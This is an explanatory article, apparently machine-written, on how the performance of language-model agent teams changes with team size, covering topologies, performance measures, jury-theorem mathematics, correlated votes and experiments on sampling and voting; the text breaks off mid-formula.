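# How Task Performance Changes with the Number of Cooperating Language-Model Agents

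## Agents, teams of agents and how their output is measured

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, carries them out with software tools, and chooses its next actions based on the results. Developers can assign a task to a single agent or to a team of ten or a thousand. Adding agents provides more computation and more chances to get the right answer, but it also leads to duplicated work, more messages for agents to read, and mistakes that spread from one agent to the next. Researchers who have measured the net effect disagree, partly because they arrange their agents differently and partly because they mean different things by "performance".

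### What an agent consists of

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and writes an answer one token at a time. Tokens are also the usual unit for measuring a model's use, since companies charge by the token and a model that writes more tokens before it answers does more computation. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token.

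*AI Agents That Matter* gives the traditional definition of an agent as an entity that perceives its environment and acts on it, which is broad enough to include a thermostat. The current usage is narrower and refers to a language model run in a loop that reads its situation, acts, and reads the result. For example, an agent repairing a program reads the error message, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the new error message and continues. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a system as a single agent if one model instance makes all the decisions in one sequence, even if it uses many tools or criticises its own work. Two or more instances that exchange messages or share a memory make a team.

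A model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a harness, the software that gives it inputs, runs the tools it calls for and returns the results. Anthropic also calls this a "scaffold". In a team, the harness also gives the agents a way to coordinate, such as a message channel or a shared folder. Two teams built on the same model can therefore perform quite differently, and published scores often combine the effects of the model and the harness. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compared 16 coding agents on 32 tasks that involved making software run faster. It used one harness for three of the models and another for the rest, so its scores rank combinations of model and harness.

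Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. Much of the appeal is that each worker has its own context window, so ten workers can together take in far more material than one agent. But each worker sees less of the whole. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at the AI company Cohere in which a worker sees the subtask that the orchestrator wrote for it, but not the full task description or the other workers' conversations. If the orchestrator leaves out a requirement, the worker cannot know about it. *OrchBench* (2026), which simulates plans for dividing up work and scores them, found extra agents most useful when the material exceeded one context window. When everything fitted in one window, coordination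 could add work without any benefit.

### Four ways to arrange a team

A team's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues distinguish four topologies, which can all be illustrated with one task, judging whether a planned merger of two companies makes sense.

In an *independent* team, three agents each research the merger and write a full assessment without seeing one another's work, so no agent can notice another's mistakes. Each agent sends its assessment only to an aggregator, which can be as simple as a script that joins the three texts or counts the verdicts.

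In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns one worker to the news about regulators, another to the companies' financial filings and a third to the likely effects on operations, then writes the assessment from their reports. The workers don't communicate with each other. Because everything passes through the orchestrator, it can notice when reports contradict each other, but it can also become a bottleneck.

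A *decentralised* team has no orchestrator. For example, three agents might each draft an assessment, then read the other two drafts and revise their own for several rounds or until they agree, as in multi-agent debate.

A *hybrid* team keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. If the worker reading the filings finds a pending lawsuit, it can directly message the worker tracking the regulators.

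An orchestrator with ten workers needs ten links, while ten agents that all write to one another need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. Very large teams therefore need another way to coordinate. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, ran up to 1,024 agents without an orchestrator. Each worker records the piece of work it is taking in a shared record, posts findings there for others to reuse, merges its code into a common workspace, and sends direct messages about urgent matters. This system is decentralised in the sense that no agent assigns the work, but it is very different from three agents revising drafts. The four arrangements are pure cases, and working systems combine features of several.

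### Four quantities called performance

The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of tasks for which the team's single final answer is correct. For agents, the "answer" is usually a state of the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports a flight as booked, where the evaluation should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of N attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one. Engineers often report it as "pass@k", where k is the number of attempts. Further attempts can only raise coverage or leave it unchanged. Coverage is most useful when a quick and reliable check, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests, can pick out the correct attempt. It is much less useful when a person would have to read all N.

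The other two quantities are the quality a team reaches in a fixed time and the time it needs to reach a fixed quality. Zhan and colleagues report both from the same runs. Their agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and the score was the share of tests that the rebuilt program passed. After six hours on five very hard programs, one agent averaged 19.31% and 128 agents averaged 28.78%. For one of the five, the document converter pandoc, they also checked when each team had passed 30%. The team of 128 agents had done so by the half-hour checkpoint, 32 agents by one hour and 8 agents by an hour and a half, while the single agent was still below 30% after two hours. Increasing the team from 8 to 128 agents therefore cut the time needed to about a third, though this estimate is rough because the checkpoints were half an hour apart.

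Developers often build teams of agents for speed. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on one project because single agents are slow on complex projects. But teams can also be slower. Samway and colleagues tested teams with an orchestrator that waited for its workers, and these took about three and a half times as long as a lone agent. The teams scored higher, and they made 44 to 140 tool calls per task before stopping, compared with about 20 for the lone agent.

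An invented example shows how far the four can differ. One agent and a team of ten work on the same 100 programming tasks, with an hour for each. The ten agents on the team work independently, and a selection program chooses which of their attempts to submit.

| Measure | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final programs after one hour | 50 | 48 |
| Tasks with at least one correct attempt (coverage) | 50 | 80 |
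| Correct final programs if the clock stops at ten minutes | 15 | 30 |
| Time until 45 final programs are correct | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |

The team's coverage looks excellent, with at least one correct attempt on 80 tasks. Its final answers are slightly worse than one agent's, because the selection program finds a correct attempt on only 48 of those tasks. The team reaches 45 correct programs sooner than the single agent, but a customer who asks for 50 would do better with the single agent, because the team never produces that many.

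### What a matched budget controls for

The ten agents in the table also used about ten times the computation. The lone agent could have reached the same coverage of 80 if given ten tries at each task. Comparing ten agents with one attempt by one agent therefore cannot separate the effect of working together from the effect of using more computation, and the difference in computation is often large. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an estimate by engineers at Anthropic that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, though a chat uses fewer tokens than one agent with tools.

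*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how this confusion can distort a result. It reanalyses figures from Choi and colleagues (2025) for 14 pairs of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among the five agents' opening answers, given before any of them had read the others, 74.7%. The debate includes producing those opening answers, so the vote took less computation. Drawing five answers and voting on them more than accounted for the debate's 4.5-point gain over a single answer, and the discussion then lowered accuracy by about three points.

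A matched budget is a comparison in which one agent and a team may spend the same amount of computation. It removes "they simply spent more" as an explanation. It leaves open what to count, though, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six candidates: tokens spent on reasoning, all tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent answers, and calls to tools or checking programs. No experiment can equalise all six at once. Even counting tokens takes some care, because agents in a debate have to read as well as write. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as many tokens as

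k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r

separate answers, where r is the share of the tokens for one answer that the answer itself takes up, the rest being the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that comes to 20. A researcher who saw ten model calls and allowed the lone agent ten answers would have given it half of what the debate used.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched only the tokens spent on reasoning. Their questions required a model to chain several facts together. With 500 reasoning tokens to spend, a single agent averaged 39.0% over four models and two sets of questions, and the best of five team designs averaged 38.0%. (With only 100 tokens several team designs came out ahead, but there, by their account, no system had room for useful reasoning.) Tran and Kiela also offer a reason why one agent should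 be hard to beat. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in its context, and M the messages that a team makes out of C. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I stands for the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. A summary can lose information about the answer and cannot create any.

The theorem is sound, but it makes two assumptions that matter in practice. The first is an ideal reader who makes full use of C. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela themselves expect teams to catch up with single agents in those cases. The second is that the single agent starts with all the evidence. If workers fetch different documents, their messages can contain new information. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication can add information only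 where agents hold different evidence.

Matching budgets also means that each agent gets fewer tokens as a team grows. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, about 4,800 tokens per trial, and concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens to reason well. Some of the harm from adding agents in such an experiment therefore comes from the fixed total, and a customer could avoid that part by paying for a full budget for each agent.

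Zhan and colleagues instead choose to hold time constant and let token use grow, so 128 agents may use roughly 128 times as many tokens as one. Their result is relevant to someone with a deadline and a large budget, but it is little evidence of how efficiently teams use tokens. Samway and colleagues, whose teams cost three to seven times as much as a single agent, divide the gain in score by the extra dollars spent. This ratio is useful to a buyer, but it compares the team with a single agent that makes no further attempts, so it doesn't show whether spending the same money on more single-agent attempts would have raised the score further.

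### The shape of the returns

A curve of task score against number of agents has a plateau if it rises and then levels off, so that past some team size, more agents add almost nothing. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied how adding agents affects a team's performance. Kim and colleagues describe the pattern in that study as logistic, an S-shaped rise that flattens at the top.

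When the score follows S(N) = a + b · log₂N, each doubling of the number of agents N adds the same b points. If b is 2, going from one agent to two adds two points, and so does going from 512 to 1,024. Each additional agent therefore adds less than the one before, but a buyer who can afford more agents can keep raising the score. Plotted against the number of doublings, the score is a straight line with no ceiling short of a perfect score, although it can look like a plateau when plotted against N.

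The *Agensh* results fall between these two. From 1 agent to 128, the average gain was about 1.4 points per doubling, with roughly 0.5 per doubling up to 8 agents, 2.9 from 8 to 32, and 1.1 from 32 to 128. On pandoc, the gain was 2.4 points per doubling up to 128 agents and 1.4 from there to 1,024. Gains shrank at the upper end but did not stop. Four team sizes and five programs are too few to tell whether gains are gradually leveling off or the gain per doubling is constant with some noise.

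In an inverted U, the score rises with team size to a peak and then falls. When Kim and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 agents with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, results peaked at seven. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares this with firms, which gain from size through specialisation and pooled resources until the cost of managing and communicating exceeds the gain. It sees a similar pattern in debates, where disagreement is productive up to a point and harmful beyond it. Performance can also fall steeply starting from small teams, as it did in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues), where each agent had one segment of a list that the team had to sort together.

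The apparent shape of any such curve depends on the range of agent counts tested and the quantity plotted. An experiment that stops at four agents would miss a peak at seven. Coverage never falls as attempts accumulate, but the accuracy of the final answer can, so the same runs may produce a rising curve for coverage and an inverted U for accuracy.

Whether performance rises steadily with each doubling of agents, plateaus, or rises and then falls makes a very large difference in forecasts of AI progress that have huge numbers of AI researchers working at once. A company that has trained a model able to do research can run as many copies as its chips allow. Going from a thousand copies to a million is about ten doublings. If each doubling brings a steady gain, the company gets ten more equal gains. If performance plateaus at a few hundred copies, it gets none. If performance follows an inverted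 U, the company would do better to split the copies among separate problems, provided it has enough problems that can proceed separately. Forecasting models often represent all this with one assumed number, the parallelism exponent, which is the power to which they raise the number of parallel workers. Experiments have used far fewer agents than these forecasts assume. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine, and they leave open whether much larger groups would organise themselves usefully or be overwhelmed by their own communication. Zhan and colleagues reached 1,024, on one program.

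## What probability theory predicts when more agents vote

In sampling and voting, several agents answer the same question without seeing one another's work, and the team gives the most common answer. Even without coordination failures, accuracy can rise towards 100% as the team grows, level off, fall from the start, or rise and then fall. Which of these happens depends on how often each agent is right, how much that varies between questions, and how often the agents make the same mistakes.

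### Condorcet's jury theorem and the coverage formula

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the first result of this kind in 1785. His theorem applies to a majority vote on a question with two possible answers, and it assumes that the voters are competent and independent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is always more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

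Suppose five voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, which has probability

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If voters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five is right about 32% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

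When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the correct one even if each voter is right less than 50% of the time. The correct answer only has to get more votes than any single wrong answer, so voters who are right 30% of the time can still choose correctly as a group if their mistakes are spread over dozens of different answers.

Coverage, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, follows a simpler rule. All N independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

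coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five independent voters are each right 40% of the time, coverage, the chance that at least one of them is right, is 92%, but their majority is right only 32% of the time. A correct answer has to appear only once to count towards coverage, but it has to be the most common answer to win a vote. If each attempt is right with probability p, each further attempt multiplies the chance that all of them are wrong by 1 − p, so coverage keeps rising as long as p is above zero. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that if the most common answer to a question is wrong but the model sometimes gives the correct one, coverage approaches 1 and voting accuracy approaches 0 as the number of attempts grows without limit.

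Over a whole test, coverage usually grows more slowly than the formula suggests for a single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tested Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 maths problems. On each problem the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but across all the problems it fell only as a power law, because the test included many problems the models almost never solved. If, for example, success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after N attempts would be 1/(N + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A single problem with p = 0.5 would remain unsolved after nine attempts only 0.2% of the time.

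### Easy and hard questions in one test

Condorcet's theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of answering correctly, and that p is the same for every question. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) lets p vary between questions. It calls a question easy if the model gives the correct answer more often than any other, and hard if some wrong answer is more common. More votes raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, so accuracy on a test that contains both can rise and then fall as votes are added.

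Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy, with each voter right 85% of the time, and half are hard, with each voter right 40% of the time.

| Voters | Vote correct, easy half | Vote correct, hard half | Vote correct, all | Coverage, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 96.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 63.9% | 98.6% |
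| 21 | 100.0% | 17.4% | 58.7% | 100.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Going from one voter to three raises accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on the easy half and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard half. Going from five to seven raises it by only about 1.5 points on the easy half and lowers it by 2.8 on the hard half. Accuracy on the easy half approaches its limit sooner because a single voter's accuracy there, 85%, is much further from 50% than the 40% on the hard half.

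Chen and colleagues derive general conditions for this pattern. Let α be the share of easy questions, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of a correct vote on easy and hard questions. Accuracy rises and then falls if p₁ + p₂ > 1 and α > 1 − 1/t, where

t = 1 + p₂(1 − p₂)(½ − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)(p₁ − ½)].

In the example, the easy share has to be above about 35%. (The theorem is misprinted with the inequality for α the other way round, as the figures in the table confirm.) The best number of votes is approximately

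K* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))],

which gives about 4 here, in line with the near tie between three voters and five. Other mixtures produce the opposite shape. If the two halves have success rates of 65% and 10%, accuracy falls slightly from one voter to three and then rises.

Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall in practice when they had GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI model, check 500 factual claims with between 2 and 1,000 calls per claim. On one hard claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so extra calls made the wrong verdict almost certain to win the vote. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) extends the theory and shows that, with the right mixture of yes-or-no questions, accuracy can switch between rising and falling any number of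 times as votes are added.

An inverted U therefore doesn't by itself show that agents interfered with one another, since these agents never communicated. With enough votes, accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct, so a plateau doesn't have to mean that the agents ran out of useful things to say. *When More Sampling Hurts* calls this share the modal ceiling. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) points out that drawing fewer samples doesn't raise the ceiling, because the most common answer to the remaining questions is still wrong.

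### Correlated votes and effective team size

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the two assumptions behind most such theorems, competence and independence, are in tension. They regard the conclusion that huge groups are infallible as an artifact of those assumptions. Language models illustrate this tension. On any one question, separate samples from a model are independent, but the model's accuracy on that question may be below 50%. Its average accuracy over many questions may be well above 50%, but then the votes are correlated because all the agents face the same hard questions.

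Let r be the correlation between two agents' results, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0 if one agent's success gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. If every pair of agents has the same r, the share of correct votes in a team of N has variance

p(1 − p)/N · [1 + (N − 1)r].

An independent team of N_eff agents would have variance p(1 − p)/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

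N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The statistician Leslie Kish used this correction for surveys that sample people in clusters, where neighbours tend to answer alike. With r = 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred count as 3.3. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that the variance never shrinks to zero while some correlation remains, so the effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/r. Even at r = 0.01, a million agents would count as only 100. This limit applies to agents that all vote on the same question, not to agents that each do a different piece of work.

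Effective team size also leaves out which way the evidence points. In the example with easy and hard halves, r across all the questions is about 0.22, so the ceiling is about 4.6 agents. A standard approximation for the accuracy of a correlated vote is

Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/N_eff)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.625 it predicts that an unlimited team would be right 71% of the time. The true figure is 50%, because the approximation uses the average p and so cannot represent half the questions going steadily wrong.

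### The Ringelmann law

The formula for N_eff takes r as given. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how r changes as a team grows. They borrow the name from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who in 1913 published measurements of people pulling on ropes, in which each person contributed less as the group got larger. They model the correlation as r = c · N^(−β), with two constants that they estimate from data. The share of the team that counts is then

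R(N) = N_eff / N = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β)).

If β = 0, the correlation is the same at every team size and N_eff levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, larger teams are less correlated and N_eff keeps growing slowly, approaching N^β/c. On one set of arithmetic problems, the paper's estimates were c = 0.34 and β = 0.25. With these values, the formula gives an N_eff of about 6 for 30 agents, and would give about 16 for 1,000 agents if it held that far. If β is 1 or more, N_eff grows in proportion to N. The largest estimated β was 0.39, so none of the teams tested came close to this last case.

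They also offer a theory of why debating agents become correlated. In each round, an agent that disagrees with the most common answer reads k peers, and each peer who holds that answer has a probability a of converting it. Agents that already hold the most common answer never switch. Once most of the team agrees, nearly every peer an agent reads holds the common answer, so a dissenter holds out for one round with probability of about (1 − a)^k and for τ rounds with probability of about (1 − a)^(kτ). If r₀ is the agreement before any discussion, the agreement afterwards is

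r ≈ 1 − (1 − r₀)(1 − a)^(kτ).

Peers and rounds affect conformity only through their product, kτ, so reading four peers in each of three rounds should produce as much conformity as reading two peers in each of six. Team size doesn't appear in the formula, so if r₀ and a stay constant as the team grows, so does r, and the team reaches a hard ceiling. The team would avoid this ceiling only if both r₀ and a shrank towards zero as it grew.

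Bertalanič and Fortuna tested the product rule with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When kτ was 12, the two arrangements' final agreement differed by at most 0.04 on both arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. When kτ was 4, the gap on multiple-choice questions reached 0.13, because one round with four peers produced more agreement than several rounds with fewer. On arithmetic problems, the typical gap was about three times as large where the agents had disagreed most at the start as where they had mostly agreed. The rule is therefore a reasonable approximation late in a debate among agents that already agree, but it is less accurate on contested questions.

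### The experiments behind the law

The main experiments used up to 30 copies of one of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Agents first answered alone, then revised their answers twice, and then the team voted. The teams took three tests: MMLU-Hard (724 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and accounting), GSM-Hard (1,017 arithmetic word problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science).

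In the debate condition, agents read their peers' answers before revising their own. Two controls used the same revision prompt. The self-correction control replaced the peers' answers with the agent's own earlier answer. In the noise control, the "peer" answers came from other questions and so contained nothing useful.

Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measure effective team size by the diversity of the answers, as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the team's answers in bits. This is 1 if all 30 agents agree, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and 30 if every answer is different. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

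| Test | One agent, accuracy | 30 debating, accuracy | 30 self-correcting, accuracy | 30 debating, N_eff | 30 self-correcting, N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 28.2% | 1.79 | 6.10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 1.15 | 1.29 |

Debating teams did about as well as self-correcting teams on all three tests, although their prompts were roughly ten times as long in total. The large gain on GSM-Hard therefore seems to come from a second look, with no extra benefit from reading peers. In debating teams of ten on GSM-Hard, 8.8% of answers went from wrong to right and only 0.5% went from right to wrong, but agents were helped as much by rereading their own work. Noise teams had about the same answer diversity on GSM-Hard as self-correcting teams (6.44 against 6.10), which also suggests that debate itself makes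 the answers converge.

The prompts told agents to give their final answer before their reasoning, so they first answered arithmetic problems without writing out any working. This may have exaggerated the benefit of revising, because agents that worked through a problem before answering might have had less to gain from revising.

On the multiple-choice tests, the ceiling was present before the agents discussed their answers. Their first answers on MMLU-Hard already had an agreement of 0.97, and debate lowered that agreement slightly. The experimenters used a sampling temperature of 0.4, which varies the answers only moderately, and they acknowledge that a higher temperature would probably have raised the ceiling.

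### How much the fit shows

Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their formula to 44 combinations of model, test and condition. These included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a small model that reasons at length before answering, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and teams that mixed three models. The fits had R² values of at least 0.97, with a median of 0.999. These values are weaker evidence for the formula than they appear, because it has two free parameters and the fitted quantity is N_eff divided by N. If N_eff stays between 1 and 2, this ratio must fall steeply as N grows, and almost any formula with a similar decline will fit well.

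Predicting large teams from small ones is a harder test. With parameters estimated from teams of two, three and five, the two-parameter formula predicted the effective size of Qwen2.5-7B teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. The error was 32% for a general power law and 73% for a logistic curve, but each had three parameters fitted to only three team sizes, so poor extrapolation was likely. Kish's formula with a constant r is a fairer comparison because it has one parameter, and its error was 8.3%. The second parameter helps mainly on GSM-Hard without debate, where answer diversity keeps growing.

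More diverse answers also aren't necessarily more accurate. On GSM-Hard, self-correcting teams had more than three times the effective size of debating teams but scored only 1.9 points higher, and the 95% interval for that difference included zero. Much of the extra diversity came from agents giving different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured correlation in whether answers were right, the effective size of self-correcting teams was also capped at about 1.4 agents. In a pilot on 30 programming problems, ten agents that each revised their own code had an effective size of 3.7 when measured by the text of their programs, but only 1.2 when measured by which tests the programs passed.

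N_eff can be low because the agents are usually right. Thirty independent agents that each answered correctly 98% of the time would agree so often that their answer diversity would be about 1.1. This complicates the finding that stronger models have tighter ceilings. Five copies of the small reasoning model counted as 1.02 agents after debating, but the model was right 87.2% of the time alone, so its copies would have agreed a great deal even without influencing each other. An analysis that controls for question difficulty gives better evidence of conformity. On MMLU-Hard, the remaining correlation in correctness was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after noise.

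### Mixing different models

Combining different models was the only change Bertalanič and Fortuna found that raised the ceiling of debating teams. Their results still show a ceiling, with β at zero, although their abstract describes the change as an escape from the hard ceiling. Replacing 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B with ten copies each of Qwen, Llama and Ministral raised N_eff from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA Diamond. The mixed teams were more accurate than the Qwen teams on GSM-Hard (32.0% against 26.4%) but less accurate on MMLU-Hard (44.5% against 57.9%). These figures come from different numbers of questions, and the mixed teams may have included weaker members. The formula also predicted mixed teams less well, with an average error of 27.4%.

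Other work also finds that different models make many of the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examined votes from 28 language models on four tasks and found that errors often fell on the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the votes of nine models judging other models' output carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

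Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only teams in which every agent had the same role, the same question and no tools, and the questions had fixed answers. They ran their strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on its own, and inferred from its high accuracy that a team of copies would count as barely more than one agent. They expect tools, separate roles and independent checking to lower the initial correlation and raise the ceiling, but did not test any of these.

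## Experiments on sampling many answers and voting

As a team grows, the result of its vote converges on the model's most common answer, so the value of voting depends on how often that answer is correct. Researchers have measured this since 2022, mostly with simple agents that each call a model once and have no tools.

### How a team counts its votes

The harness sends the same question to a model N times, with some randomness in the choice of each token so that the responses differ. A program then extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) called this procedure self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their prompts contained worked examples that ended with "The answer is" followed by the answer, so the model's responses usually ended the same way. The program counted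 only what came after that phrase and ignored the reasoning before it.

Even short answers need some cleaning, because "12" and "twelve" would otherwise get separate votes. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025), the program removes formatting and turns numbers written as words into numerals. Longer outputs are harder to count, since two correct computer programs rarely match character for character. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, therefore gave each answer sᵢ a score for its total similarity to the others,

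V(sᵢ) = Σ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i,

and returned the answer with the highest score. For maths, the similarity depends on whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. For multiple-choice questions, the method simply counts how often each option occurs. For code, they used BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many short sequences of words two texts share. This favours the most typical-looking program, which may not work, because a working program and a broken one can differ by a single character.

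Extra votes can lower performance when answers are compared poorly. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that samples several candidates for each action and chooses the one with the most votes. Its success rate on the Online-Mind2Web test fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote. Voting only on final answers avoids this problem if the answers are multiple-choice. In *Aviary* (2024), this kind of voting raised the accuracy of tool-using agents by about 20 percentage points on two sets of biology questions, after the researchers had excluded failed runs and those in which the agent was unsure.

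### The first experiments

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 20 to 540 billion parameters. They compared a vote of 40 sampled answers with a single "greedy" answer, for which the model takes the most likely token at every step. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, but raised that of UL2-20B only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with and without voting.

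"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" tested 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples and concluded that 5 or 10 usually give most of the gain. For the model UL2, this was clearer on some tests than on others. On AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test, UL2 scored 19.7% with one sample, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, it scored 9.5%, 11.3%, 12.3% and 15.0% with the same numbers of samples, so going from ten samples to 40 added about as much as going from one to ten. UL2 scored 23.6% on AQuA with a single greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at each step instead of sampling at random. This is well above its score with one random sample, so part of the early gain from voting only made up for the accuracy lost by sampling.

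Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, extended the method to more kinds of task and called each model call an agent. They compared one agent with 40:

| Test | Llama2-13B | Llama2-70B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 35% → 59% | 54% → 74% | 73% → 85% | 88% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 3% → 9% | 5% → 11% | 29% → 39% | 40% |
| Chess (tracking pieces) | 14% → 18% | 12% → 13% | 51% → 55% | 65% |
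| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42% → 51% | 55% → 60% | 59% → 70% | 77% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 14% → 18% | 24% → 33% | 67% → 73% | 88% |

The paper became known for its claim that many copies of a small model can match a large one. On GSM8K, about 15 agents using Llama2-13B matched one using Llama2-70B, so roughly 19 points of the small model's 24-point gain came from the first 15 agents. But across the table's 15 comparisons between 40 agents and one agent using the next stronger model, the 40 agents win only five, two of them by a single point. Forty agents using GPT-3.5 never match one using GPT-4. Matching the large model also took more computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so 15 answers from the 13-billion-parameter model take nearly three times as much as one answer of the same length from the 70-billion-parameter model.

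Li and colleagues also report that voting helps more on harder tasks, but this depends on how one measures the gain. They compared results on two maths tests, MATH and the easier GSM8K. The largest relative gain was 200%, on MATH, but that was a rise from 3% to 9%, or only six percentage points. Every model gained more percentage points on GSM8K.

In a controlled experiment, GPT-3.5 had to add up S products of two random integers between −I and I, then say which of K intervals contained the total. As I rose from 10 to 400, the gain from voting over 40 answers grew until I reached 100 or 200, then shrank. One would expect this if voting adds little when the model is nearly always right and cannot help when the correct answer is seldom the most common. The gain also grew with the number of products, since a mistake in any of them can make the total wrong. Voting on each step before starting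 the next worked better than voting once at the end.

### Coverage and the selection problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, asked how often a correct answer appears at all. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on two sets of maths word problems, a set of formal proofs and a set of competitive programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where an agent with tools repairs real software, they made 250 separate attempts per problem. To estimate coverage for smaller numbers of attempts, they counted the correct samples C among all N samples for a problem and calculated

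1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

which is the probability that k samples drawn at random from the N include at least one correct one.

On SWE-bench Lite, coverage with the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. That is about five points per doubling. Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems over 10,000 attempts. For most combinations of model and task, coverage c after k attempts approximately followed

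c ≈ exp(a · k^b),

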